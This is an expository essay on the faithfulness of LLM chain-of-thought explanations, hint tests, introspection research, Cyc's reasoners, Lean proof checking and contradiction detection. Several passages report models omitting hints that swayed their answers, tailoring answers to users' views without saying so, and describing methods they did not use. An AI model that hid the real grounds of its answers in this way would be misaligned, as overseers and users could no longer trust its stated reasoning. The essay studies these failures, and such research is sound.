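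Turpin and others introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they arranged the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct choice always had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

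Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models trained to reason at length mention hints that change their answers. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't seem to be the main reason for the omissions.

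Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including the professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, and an answer that had supposedly come from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that they had acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these, or 69.7%. A different classifier, which searched for keywords and passed doubtful cases to three other LLMs, put the figure at 82.6%. The two methods differ much more for some individual models:

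| Model | Acknowledged the hint, keywords and three LLMs | Acknowledged the hint, Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The keyword search accepted any typical phrase, such as "the professor believes", while Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The results differ most for the professor's opinion, which models acknowledged 97.3% of the time according to the keyword search and 53.9% according to Sonnet 4. Models acknowledged the stolen answer more often than the professor's opinion when Sonnet 4 was the judge, but less often under the keyword search. Claims about which influences models tend to omit are therefore uncertain. The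 lack of a clear link between faithfulness and size is less surprising, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A single percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions. Still, in both studies DeepSeek-R1 often left out the hint that had changed its answer, in about a quarter of cases even on Young's figure.

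Users often read only the final answer, which leaves out the hint more often than the chain of thought does. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

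*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Turpin's trick of always giving the correct answer the same letter had hardly any effect on these newer models.

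Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out, one at a time, the parts of the question that the explanation had cited. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They take this as a sign that the stated reasoning often did not determine the answer, but it is weak evidence. If a patient has four symptoms of the same disease, a good doctor will usually make the same diagnosis from three of them, even though each symptom may have contributed to the original diagnosis.

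Many researchers nevertheless rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used them, and in 21.7% the method or a safety claim depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual reasoning. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Influences that nobody planted as a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model tailors its answer to what the user seems to believe, which is closer to ordinary use than a hint in a quiz. One scenario is a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers gave the model evidence of the user's politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails, in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. They checked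 whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter criterion than whether it mentioned the user's views.

All fifteen models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the preference came through a tool than in a message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close that gap.

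These figures probably overstate the problem. Each issue had only two sides, and averaged over the models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the user's preference. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but some answers must still have agreed with the user by chance, and in those cases there was no tailoring to report. Chance agreement does not explain why the same words led to fewer acknowledgements when they came through a tool.

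Some failures occur without a planted cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and others in which a model may answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, with an argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pair suggests that something other than the comparison led to "yes". Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later adds 13, the correct length, without comment. The final answer is right, but it does not follow from the written steps.

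### Is an omission unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. An LLM's answer depends on a vast number of simultaneous calculations, so any account of them in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. An account that leaves out the hint may still be accurate about the rest.

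Researchers applied other tests to explanations that had failed the hint test. One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain of thought must have mattered. Another trains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

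The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Replacing the text with dots tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and the hint test checks whether the reasoning is complete. An answer can depend on reasoning that is incomplete. For example, a professor's opinion may slant the argument that the model writes, which may then change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found cases in which part of a hint's influence passed through a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. The written argument contributed to the answer, but a reader would not know why the model had argued for that side.

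They also sampled many explanations for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For the professor's opinion, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, reached nearly 90% with sixteen attempts, which they interpret as a sign that the omissions were a matter of selection. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. The measure is lenient, because a patient normally gets one explanation. If the attempts were independent, a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would mention it at least once in sixteen attempts with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

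The objection refutes the claim that chains of thought play no part in producing the answer. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer, because leaving out a factor that would have reversed the answer is a serious gap, whichever term is used for it.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's calculations directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for finding patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts and tracing how they affect one another. Researchers can then suppress or replace a pattern and see whether the output changes as expected.

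They used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model follows two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. That explanation is plausible and the method is correct, but the model did not use it.

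Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding. If so, nothing in its training connected the explanation to the method. Barez and colleagues include this case in their evidence about chains of thought, but the model explained its method only after answering, so the case shows more about explanations given on request than about reasoning that a model writes before answering.

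Using the same method, the researchers found that the reasoning the model wrote before its answer matched its internal computation in some cases but not in others. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was computing the square root of 64, and the researchers found the corresponding step inside the network. In a harder problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5. It could not compute the cosine, but a hint in the question gave the final result as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint by dividing 4 by 5.

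Without a hint, the model sometimes produced an explanation that described calculating the cosine, though the researchers could find no sign that it had. They cannot rule out a calculation, because their method captures only a fraction of what happens in the model, even for short prompts. A person needed several hours to understand the result for a few dozen words, so in 2025 the method was practical for studying examples but not for checking every answer.

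### Whether models can report their internal states

An LLM might describe its reasoning faithfully if it had some access to its own internal states. Researchers test for such access by adding the activity pattern for a known concept to the network while it runs, then asking the model whether it detects anything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, the researchers tell the model that they may inject a thought, and they count a full success only if the model reports one and names the right concept or a closely related one.

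*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria for introspection, so an accurate report alone is not enough. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that reads its own strange output and infers that something is wrong. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, so converting an injected pattern directly into words does not qualify.

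*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models could sometimes detect and name an injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but the paper calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". How researchers ask also matters. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when the question was plain, injecting a concept raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When researchers added an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of a "yes" with an injection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points.

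*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for such results. Models could not reliably tell an injected state from a manipulation of the input text, which suggests that they detect something unusual without identifying it as internal. In another experiment, models had to predict labels derived from their own internal states. Programs that saw only the input text did just as well, so the task did not require access to those states.

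Studies with stricter controls have mostly found no evidence that models can accurately report what is happening inside them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) covers eight models and more than 78,000 measurements. The researchers altered one part of the computation and asked the model what had changed, and no model's reports were good enough to detect the alteration. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers induced a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. The information was available inside the network, since they could still read the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. But the model did not use this information when they asked about the state in various ways. Its reports hardly differed from those in control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

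The models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* had at most 15 billion parameters, so the larger Claude models may really be better at this. But a faithful explanation requires reporting which of many ordinary influences decided an answer, which is much harder than detecting one strongly planted concept.

### When the task needs written reasoning

A chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model cannot solve the problem without one. The written steps then work like the intermediate results in a long multiplication on paper. *The AI Black Box* (2025), an article from Massachusetts General Hospital, calls this "necessity-based transparency" and gives the diagnosis of a mysterious illness as an example. By contrast, a model may recognise an obvious abnormality on an X-ray at once and add an explanation out of habit.

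Some evidence supports this distinction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also argues that how much the chain of thought contributes depends on the difficulty of the task. It tests for this contribution by inserting errors into the written steps. If the errors carry through to what the model writes next, the model was using those steps.

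Difficulty alone is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful, though. The cosine problem was harder for Claude than the square root, but its explanation was less faithful, because Claude could not solve the problem at all and writing out steps did not help. Arcuschin and others also found that models made nonsensical leaps on problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and still reached the right answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. The steps before that point may have been necessary, but a reader cannot tell where that point was.

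A chain of thought can also be incomplete even when the answer depends on every written step. In a long diagnosis, for example, it may leave out that the user's own guess influenced which disease the model considered first. An incomplete chain of thought can still help someone looking for errors or signs of misconduct, because a warning sign is informative, although the absence of one is much less so.

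Another approach, by Lyu and others and described by Young, is to have an LLM translate the question into a program that ordinary software then runs to produce the answer. The program is then the reasoning that produced the answer, much as in s(CASP). But it only covers the reasoning after the translation. A misleading hint could still affect which program the LLM writes, and many open-ended questions cannot be translated into a program.

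## What deductive competence covers and how it is achieved

An explanation can faithfully report bad reasoning, so people who rely on an AI also need its reasoning to be good. The most dependable kind of reasoning is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, so anyone who accepts the premises and can follow the steps has no reason to doubt the result. Lenat and Marcus ask that an AI perform the same types of deduction as people, as deeply as people generally reason.

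### The types of deduction

Most of the types they name are so ordinary that people rarely notice using them:

| Type | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens (applying an if-then rule) | If a parcel weighs over 20 kg, it goes by lorry. This one weighs 25 kg. | It goes by lorry. |
| Arithmetic | Four people are in a room and another comes in. | There are five. |
| Exhaustive search | Every legal move open to a chess player allows a reply that leads to checkmate. | The game is lost. |
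| Connectives (and, or, not) | The key is in the drawer or the coat. It is not in the drawer. | It is in the coat. |
| Redundancy | A list of medicines includes paracetamol and acetaminophen, which are two names for one drug. | The second entry adds nothing. |

Missing the redundancy in the last row could lead a nurse to give a double dose. Lenat and Marcus also count noticing a blatant contradiction as deduction.

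The word "not" needs particular care, because failing to conclude P is different from concluding that P is false. If an airline's complete passenger list does not include Smith, Smith is not on the plane. But a patient's file may be incomplete, so a patient whose file mentions no penicillin allergy may still have one. This is why s(CASP) distinguishes a lack of evidence for a statement from evidence that it is false.

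Quantifiers, the words "every" and "some", are a separate item on the list. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but in logic the symbols ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for every") come in a different order:

- **One king for everyone:** ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) ⇒ king(x, y)). There is an x such that, for every y, if y is a Swede, then x is y's king.
- **A mother for each:** ∀y (Swede(y) ⇒ ∃x mother(x, y)). For every y, if y is a Swede, then there is an x who is y's mother.

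The king formula implies that any two Swedes have a king in common, while the mother formula leaves open whether they have the same mother. The king formula does not rule out a second king, so Lenat and Marcus add a separate rule that people generally have only one king at a time. English speakers pick the right reading because they know about monarchies and families. A program that translates English into logic needs the same knowledge before it can start deducing.

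Modal expressions, such as "believes that", "hopes that" and "it is possible that", take a whole statement as their object, and people nest them easily. One of Lenat and Marcus's examples begins "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to", which in a formal language becomes something like hopes(Ukraine, believes(US, plans(Putin, …))). Some ordinary deductions fail inside such a statement. Suppose Tom believes that his neighbour is honest, but the neighbour is a burglar. It does not follow that Tom believes the burglar is honest. In 2023 ChatGPT gave the wrong answer when Lenat and Marcus asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. People hardly ever write down that cats can breathe, because everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does.

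The human standard is lower than it may sound. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, and asked which they had to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but typically about one person in ten gets it right. An AI could fail this test and still reason as deeply as people generally do. That may be acceptable in conversation, but a hospital would probably want more reliable deduction.

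No system could meet a standard that required it to deduce everything that logically follows from what it knows, because any set of statements has infinitely many consequences, most of them useless. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning. It could work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, although nobody had entered that fact. The hard part is finding the few conclusions that matter. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to regard this search for correct inferences as the main problem.

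### Why expressive languages are slow

The search becomes harder as the formal language becomes richer. Propositional logic, the simplest case, treats each complete statement, such as "Anna has a mother", as a unit. A program can test whether a conclusion follows by trying every combination of true and false. With 30 statements there are 2³⁰ combinations, just over a billion, but good programs can skip most of them. The search always ends, but the language has no variables, so "every Swede has a mother" requires a separate statement for each of more than ten million Swedes.

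First-order logic has variables and quantifiers, so one formula covers them all. This expressiveness also means that a search for a proof may never end. Suppose a program knows that everyone has a mother, and somebody asks whether any of Anna's ancestors in the female line was a dentist. The program can consider her mother, her mother's mother, and so on indefinitely. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the premises imply that one of these women was a dentist, but otherwise it may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows from its premises in first-order logic.

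Higher-order logic also allows general statements about properties and relations. Cyc's language, CycL, allows these as well as statements about other statements, which are needed to represent beliefs and hopes. On the standard interpretation of higher-order logic, no procedure can derive everything that follows from a set of premises, even with unlimited time.

A designer therefore has to give up some expressiveness, some speed, or the guarantee that the system will find every valid conclusion. Most symbolic systems give up expressiveness. Many use a knowledge graph, which stores simple links such as "Karin is the mother of Anna" for quick lookup. Lenat and Marcus dismiss such restricted languages as "baby-talk" because they cannot represent much of what people ordinarily say. Cyc keeps an expressive language but is not guaranteed to find every valid conclusion.

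### How Cyc reasons quickly

Cyc separates what the system knows from how it reasons. The process has several steps:

1. The staff write every statement in CycL, which is expressive but slow to reason with.
2. The system also stores many of these statements in other forms, each suited to a specialised reasoner. A reasoner is a program that solves one kind of problem fast.
3. When a question arrives, the system considers all its reasoners and runs the most efficient one that can make progress.
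4. It then treats what remains as a new problem and repeats the selection.
5. Each reasoner has an estimate of how long it will need. The system skips those that would take too long and interrupts those that exceed their estimate.
6. It stops when it has an answer or has used up the time allowed, which depends on the application. A conversation allows much less time than a research project.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with the question of whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A general program would have to follow links from Austin to Texas, Texas to the United States, and so on, which can take dozens of steps. A Cyc reasoner instead works out in advance every pair of places in which one contains the other, then looks up the answer. For a chain of 30 places, that means storing 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs instead of 29 links. The method uses more memory to save time, and the system has to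 update the stored pairs when a link changes.

Other reasoners are narrower. One solves sets of linear equations, another applies the quadratic formula, and a third balances chemical equations. The staff often add a reasoner when Cyc gets the right answers too slowly. They show Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts in the field and ask how the experts avoid all those steps. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

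For many years Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any statement in CycL. It was the last resort, and so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. The team turned it off about a decade before the 2023 paper, and Lenat wrote that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

This admission is more persuasive than most of the paper's claims because it doesn't make the project look good. It supports the view that general theorem proving is impractical with so much knowledge in such a rich language, but it doesn't establish that the specialised reasoners find everything they should. The theorem prover received only the questions they had failed to solve, and some of those presumably had answers. So when Cyc finds no argument for P, P may be false, it may not follow from Cyc's knowledge base, or the search may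 have stopped too soon.

All these figures come from the developers, and outsiders have had little to test them with. In 2015 Marcus himself and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks either. The harsh history of the project that Tsai quotes draws on archives, which can document missed forecasts but not how often Cyc reasons correctly. Tudor and colleagues object that running so many reasoners takes a lot of computing power, and choosing between them takes more. The objection is reasonable, but they offer no measurements, and their own s(CASP) has never had to work with tens of millions of statements.

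### Deduction in ordinary text

An LLM deduces by writing, mostly in its chain of thought, and has no separate component that applies rules of logic. It can reason about anything it can put into words, including nested hopes and beliefs, at the same speed whatever the subject. However, its steps are not guaranteed to be valid. Training makes valid steps more likely, and a model can notice and correct its own mistakes, but it checks its steps with the same fallible process that produced them.

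Researchers can test this kind of reasoning by changing a problem in ways that should not affect its difficulty. In 2024, Mirzadeh and others at Apple varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. Changing only the numbers lowered the accuracy of every model they tested. They then added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the test, such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

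ZebraLogic, a 2025 benchmark by Lin and others, varies how much reasoning a problem needs. It has 1,000 puzzles about who lives in which house, with clues such as "the person who drinks tea lives next to the teacher". Each puzzle has one solution, and a program can check the answers. The largest have six houses and six attributes, which allows (6!)⁶, or about 10¹⁷, possible arrangements. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original study, solved about four in five puzzles overall, but fewer than half in the group of largest puzzles. One would expect this decline if small errors accumulate, or if a model cannot organise a long search.

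Those models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction in the 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes a harder test from the same year, in which an experimental OpenAI model took the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school pupils. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access, code or mathematical software. Three former medallists independently graded its written proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

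Marcus had recently argued that the newest models increasingly relied on symbolic tools, such as programs that run code, to overcome the limits of pure language models. The model in this test apparently sustained long deductions without such tools. Marcus called the achievement impressive and asked what each problem had cost and whether the ability would carry over to other sciences. OpenAI ran the test itself and did not publish those details, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot deduce.

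According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says that its models' scores on existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated by 2026, so it turned to unsolved research problems. These problems had no answer key, so the difficulty shifted from producing a proof to checking whether it was right.

First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, showed how much work checking a proof can be. Entrants had a week to get their AI models to solve ten research-level questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A model can produce in hours a long argument that takes a specialist weeks to check, and a single invalid step may ruin the argument.

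### Letting a program check the proof

A third approach combines an LLM with a symbolic system. The LLM proposes a proof, and a proof checker verifies it. Lean, the best-known system of this kind, has a formal language for stating theorems and a small core program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem as a formal statement.
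2. The model proposes a formal proof.
3. Lean either accepts the proof or rejects it and identifies the step that fails.
4. The model revises the proof and tries again.

This works because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. It takes a while to factor 1,022,117 into two primes by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that it equals 1,009 × 1,013. The model may guess, make mistakes or use methods that nobody understands without affecting the validity of a proof that passes the check. Cyc's designers had to find an efficient way to search an expressive logic, whereas here the LLM searches and the symbolic part only checks the result.

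Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this combination explains why technology companies are so interested in mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine that people now think the key to general intelligence is combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics.

OpenAI took this route in August 2026 with ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments for a total of roughly $2,000 at the company's usual prices. People then used the same model to write up the arguments, and the model translated each one into Lean. A Lean author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so readers need to check for these gaps. Quartz reports that the ten proofs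 had none.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, an unreleased model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances in mathematics.

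A much larger release followed on 6 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family contains a result along with its consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems in the evaluation that produced the manuscripts. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI included Lean versions of many proofs and warned that the others could contain errors.

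OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 others for problems ranging from faulty proofs to citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the release. That figure is not an error rate, because nobody could have examined all 722 in a day and some of the corrections were minor. It also doesn't measure how often the model is wrong, because the release left out the problems the model had failed to solve.

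By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders begin to estimate how reliable it is on a new problem.

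The withdrawn papers illustrate why formal proofs matter for trust. The model could produce hundreds of apparently new results, yet it still got a sign wrong. If someone had translated the faulty argument into Lean step by step, the checker would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

Checking also requires access to the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in the strict sense that mathematicians require. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

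### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean verifies that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people take it to mean. For example, Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative values, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this convention might read a formula as ordinary subtraction and believe that Lean has verified that claim, when the valid proof is of a different one.

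A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes solution does not correspond to the accompanying paper, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the flaw is unlikely to be fatal, since he believes the Lean code does reflect a solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has not verified the proof that mathematicians have been reading, and the paper resembles an unfaithful chain of thought because its argument differs from the verified one.

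The same thing can happen with much simpler mathematics. To illustrate arithmetic in symbolic systems, Tudor and colleagues use a program that relates the size of a loan to its repayments. For 12 payments at 1% interest per period, they give P = 6.14R + 0.38B, where P is the amount borrowed, R the regular payment and B the balance left at the end. The correct formula for those terms is P = 11.26R + 0.89B. Their numbers fit a loan with ten payments at 10%, so the program probably computed a correct answer to a different query. A reader who assumed symbolic arithmetic must be right would not notice the mismatch.

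Outside mathematics, translation into a formal language is even harder. In an old story from research on language understanding, a program represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". It also had a rule that anyone who falls into a river drowns if they cannot swim and have no friends to rescue them. When someone fell into a river, the program concluded that gravity had drowned, since gravity could not swim and had no friends. A proof checker would have approved every step, because the error was in the translation.

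A proof also depends on its premises. Mathematicians work from a small set of shared axioms and state any other assumptions in the theorem, so their premises are relatively easy to inspect. Common-sense reasoning relies on far more premises, and a missing one can matter as much as a stated one. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it was melted down. Its knowledge base included the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not the fact that a statue has to keep its shape.

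Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a valid proof does not establish that a result is new or important. Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a proof that passes a proof checker may not help them do so.

Doctors usually worry more about whether the premises are true than about whether the conclusion follows from them. A proof checker could confirm that a recommendation for the heart patient follows from the guidelines and an ejection fraction of 0.35, but it could not detect that somebody had entered another patient's measurement or that the guidelines had an unwritten exception.

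## Detecting contradictions

Classical logic gives a drastic reason to care about contradictions: if a set of premises contains one, every statement whatsoever follows from it. Suppose a patient's record states both that she is allergic to penicillin and that she is not. Each of these steps is valid:

1. She is allergic to penicillin. (The record states this.)
2. She is allergic to penicillin, or the Moon is made of cheese. (An "or" statement is true if either part is true.)
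3. She is not allergic to penicillin. (The record states this too.)
4. The Moon is made of cheese. (Step 3 rules out the first part of step 2, which leaves the second.)

Any other statement could replace the one about the Moon. Logicians call this explosion. Explosion is a practical problem for a program that tries to prove a conclusion by assuming its opposite and looking for a contradiction, as in the example of the smiling parent. If the knowledge base already contains a contradiction, the program can find one whatever it assumes, so it can "prove" any answer.

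In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, but people don't reason this way. A doctor who notices two contradictory entries in a record doesn't draw unrelated conclusions from them, but she can't rely on either entry until she finds out which is wrong. Someone who gets two incompatible answers from a chatbot is in the same position. Some logics, called paraconsistent, have weaker rules under which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, but applying them doesn't show which entry to believe.

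### Why the requirement covers only "blatant" contradictions

Although Tudor and colleagues list inconsistency detection as an addition, Lenat and Marcus already include it under deduction, where they require an AI to recognise when one statement "blatantly contradicts another". The word "blatantly" keeps this requirement achievable. Anyone can see that "Romeo dies" conflicts with "Romeo survives", but some contradictions can be found only through a long deduction. Even the logician Gottlob Frege would have failed a requirement to notice every contradiction. He tried to derive arithmetic from a few axioms and published the first volume in 1893. In 1902, when the second volume was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms contradicted one another.

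A contradiction can also be spread over several statements:

- Everyone on the ward takes ibuprofen.
- Nobody with kidney disease takes ibuprofen.
- Mr Hill is on the ward and has kidney disease.

Any two of these can be true together. The rules about ibuprofen, for example, are compatible if nobody on the ward has kidney disease. The three cannot all be true, so a program that only compared statements two at a time would miss the contradiction. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests LLM agents on this with 700 memos containing 2,500 statements. One memo has Ms Lee teaching Algebra 101, another has her teaching on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third has the Algebra teacher working on Friday at 2 p.m. The agent must find the 15 memos whose claims conflict with the rest.

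Even checking every pair of statements for contradictions takes a long time. A set of n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten million statements contain about 50 trillion, which would take about 19 months to check at a million comparisons a second. Checking every group of three at the same speed would take about five million years. A program can skip most of these groups by comparing only statements that have a term in common, but a contradiction may involve a larger group of four or even forty statements.

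Each check can also be hard. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion are inconsistent, so checking consistency is as difficult as deduction. In propositional logic, a program has to look for a combination of true and false values for the basic statements that makes the whole set true. It can quickly check whether a given combination works, but finding one may require searching an enormous number of combinations. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this problem is what is now called NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling and routing problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved it. Many practical cases are much easier than the worst ones, and good programs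 solve some with millions of variables.

In first-order logic, the search for a contradiction, like the search for a proof, may never end. A program can show that a large knowledge base is inconsistent by finding a contradiction, but finding none after a week does not show that the knowledge base is consistent.

### Contexts and constraints

Cyc's software warns an editor when a new axiom seems to conflict with an old one. Lenat and Marcus think this is usually a good thing, because it prompts the editor to work out the circumstances in which each statement holds. For example, "The king of Sweden is Gustaf VI Adolf" conflicts with "The king of Sweden is Carl XVI Gustaf" until the editor assigns the first to 1960 and the second to 2020.

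Cyc stores such statements in separate contexts, which are sets of statements that share certain assumptions, such as a period, a place or what some group believes. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, and they inherit statements from more general ones. The context for Canadian professional hockey, for instance, is a special case of those for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period since 1900 and the real world. Separate contexts let Cyc store statements about the Jedi of *Star Wars* without treating them as true of the real world.

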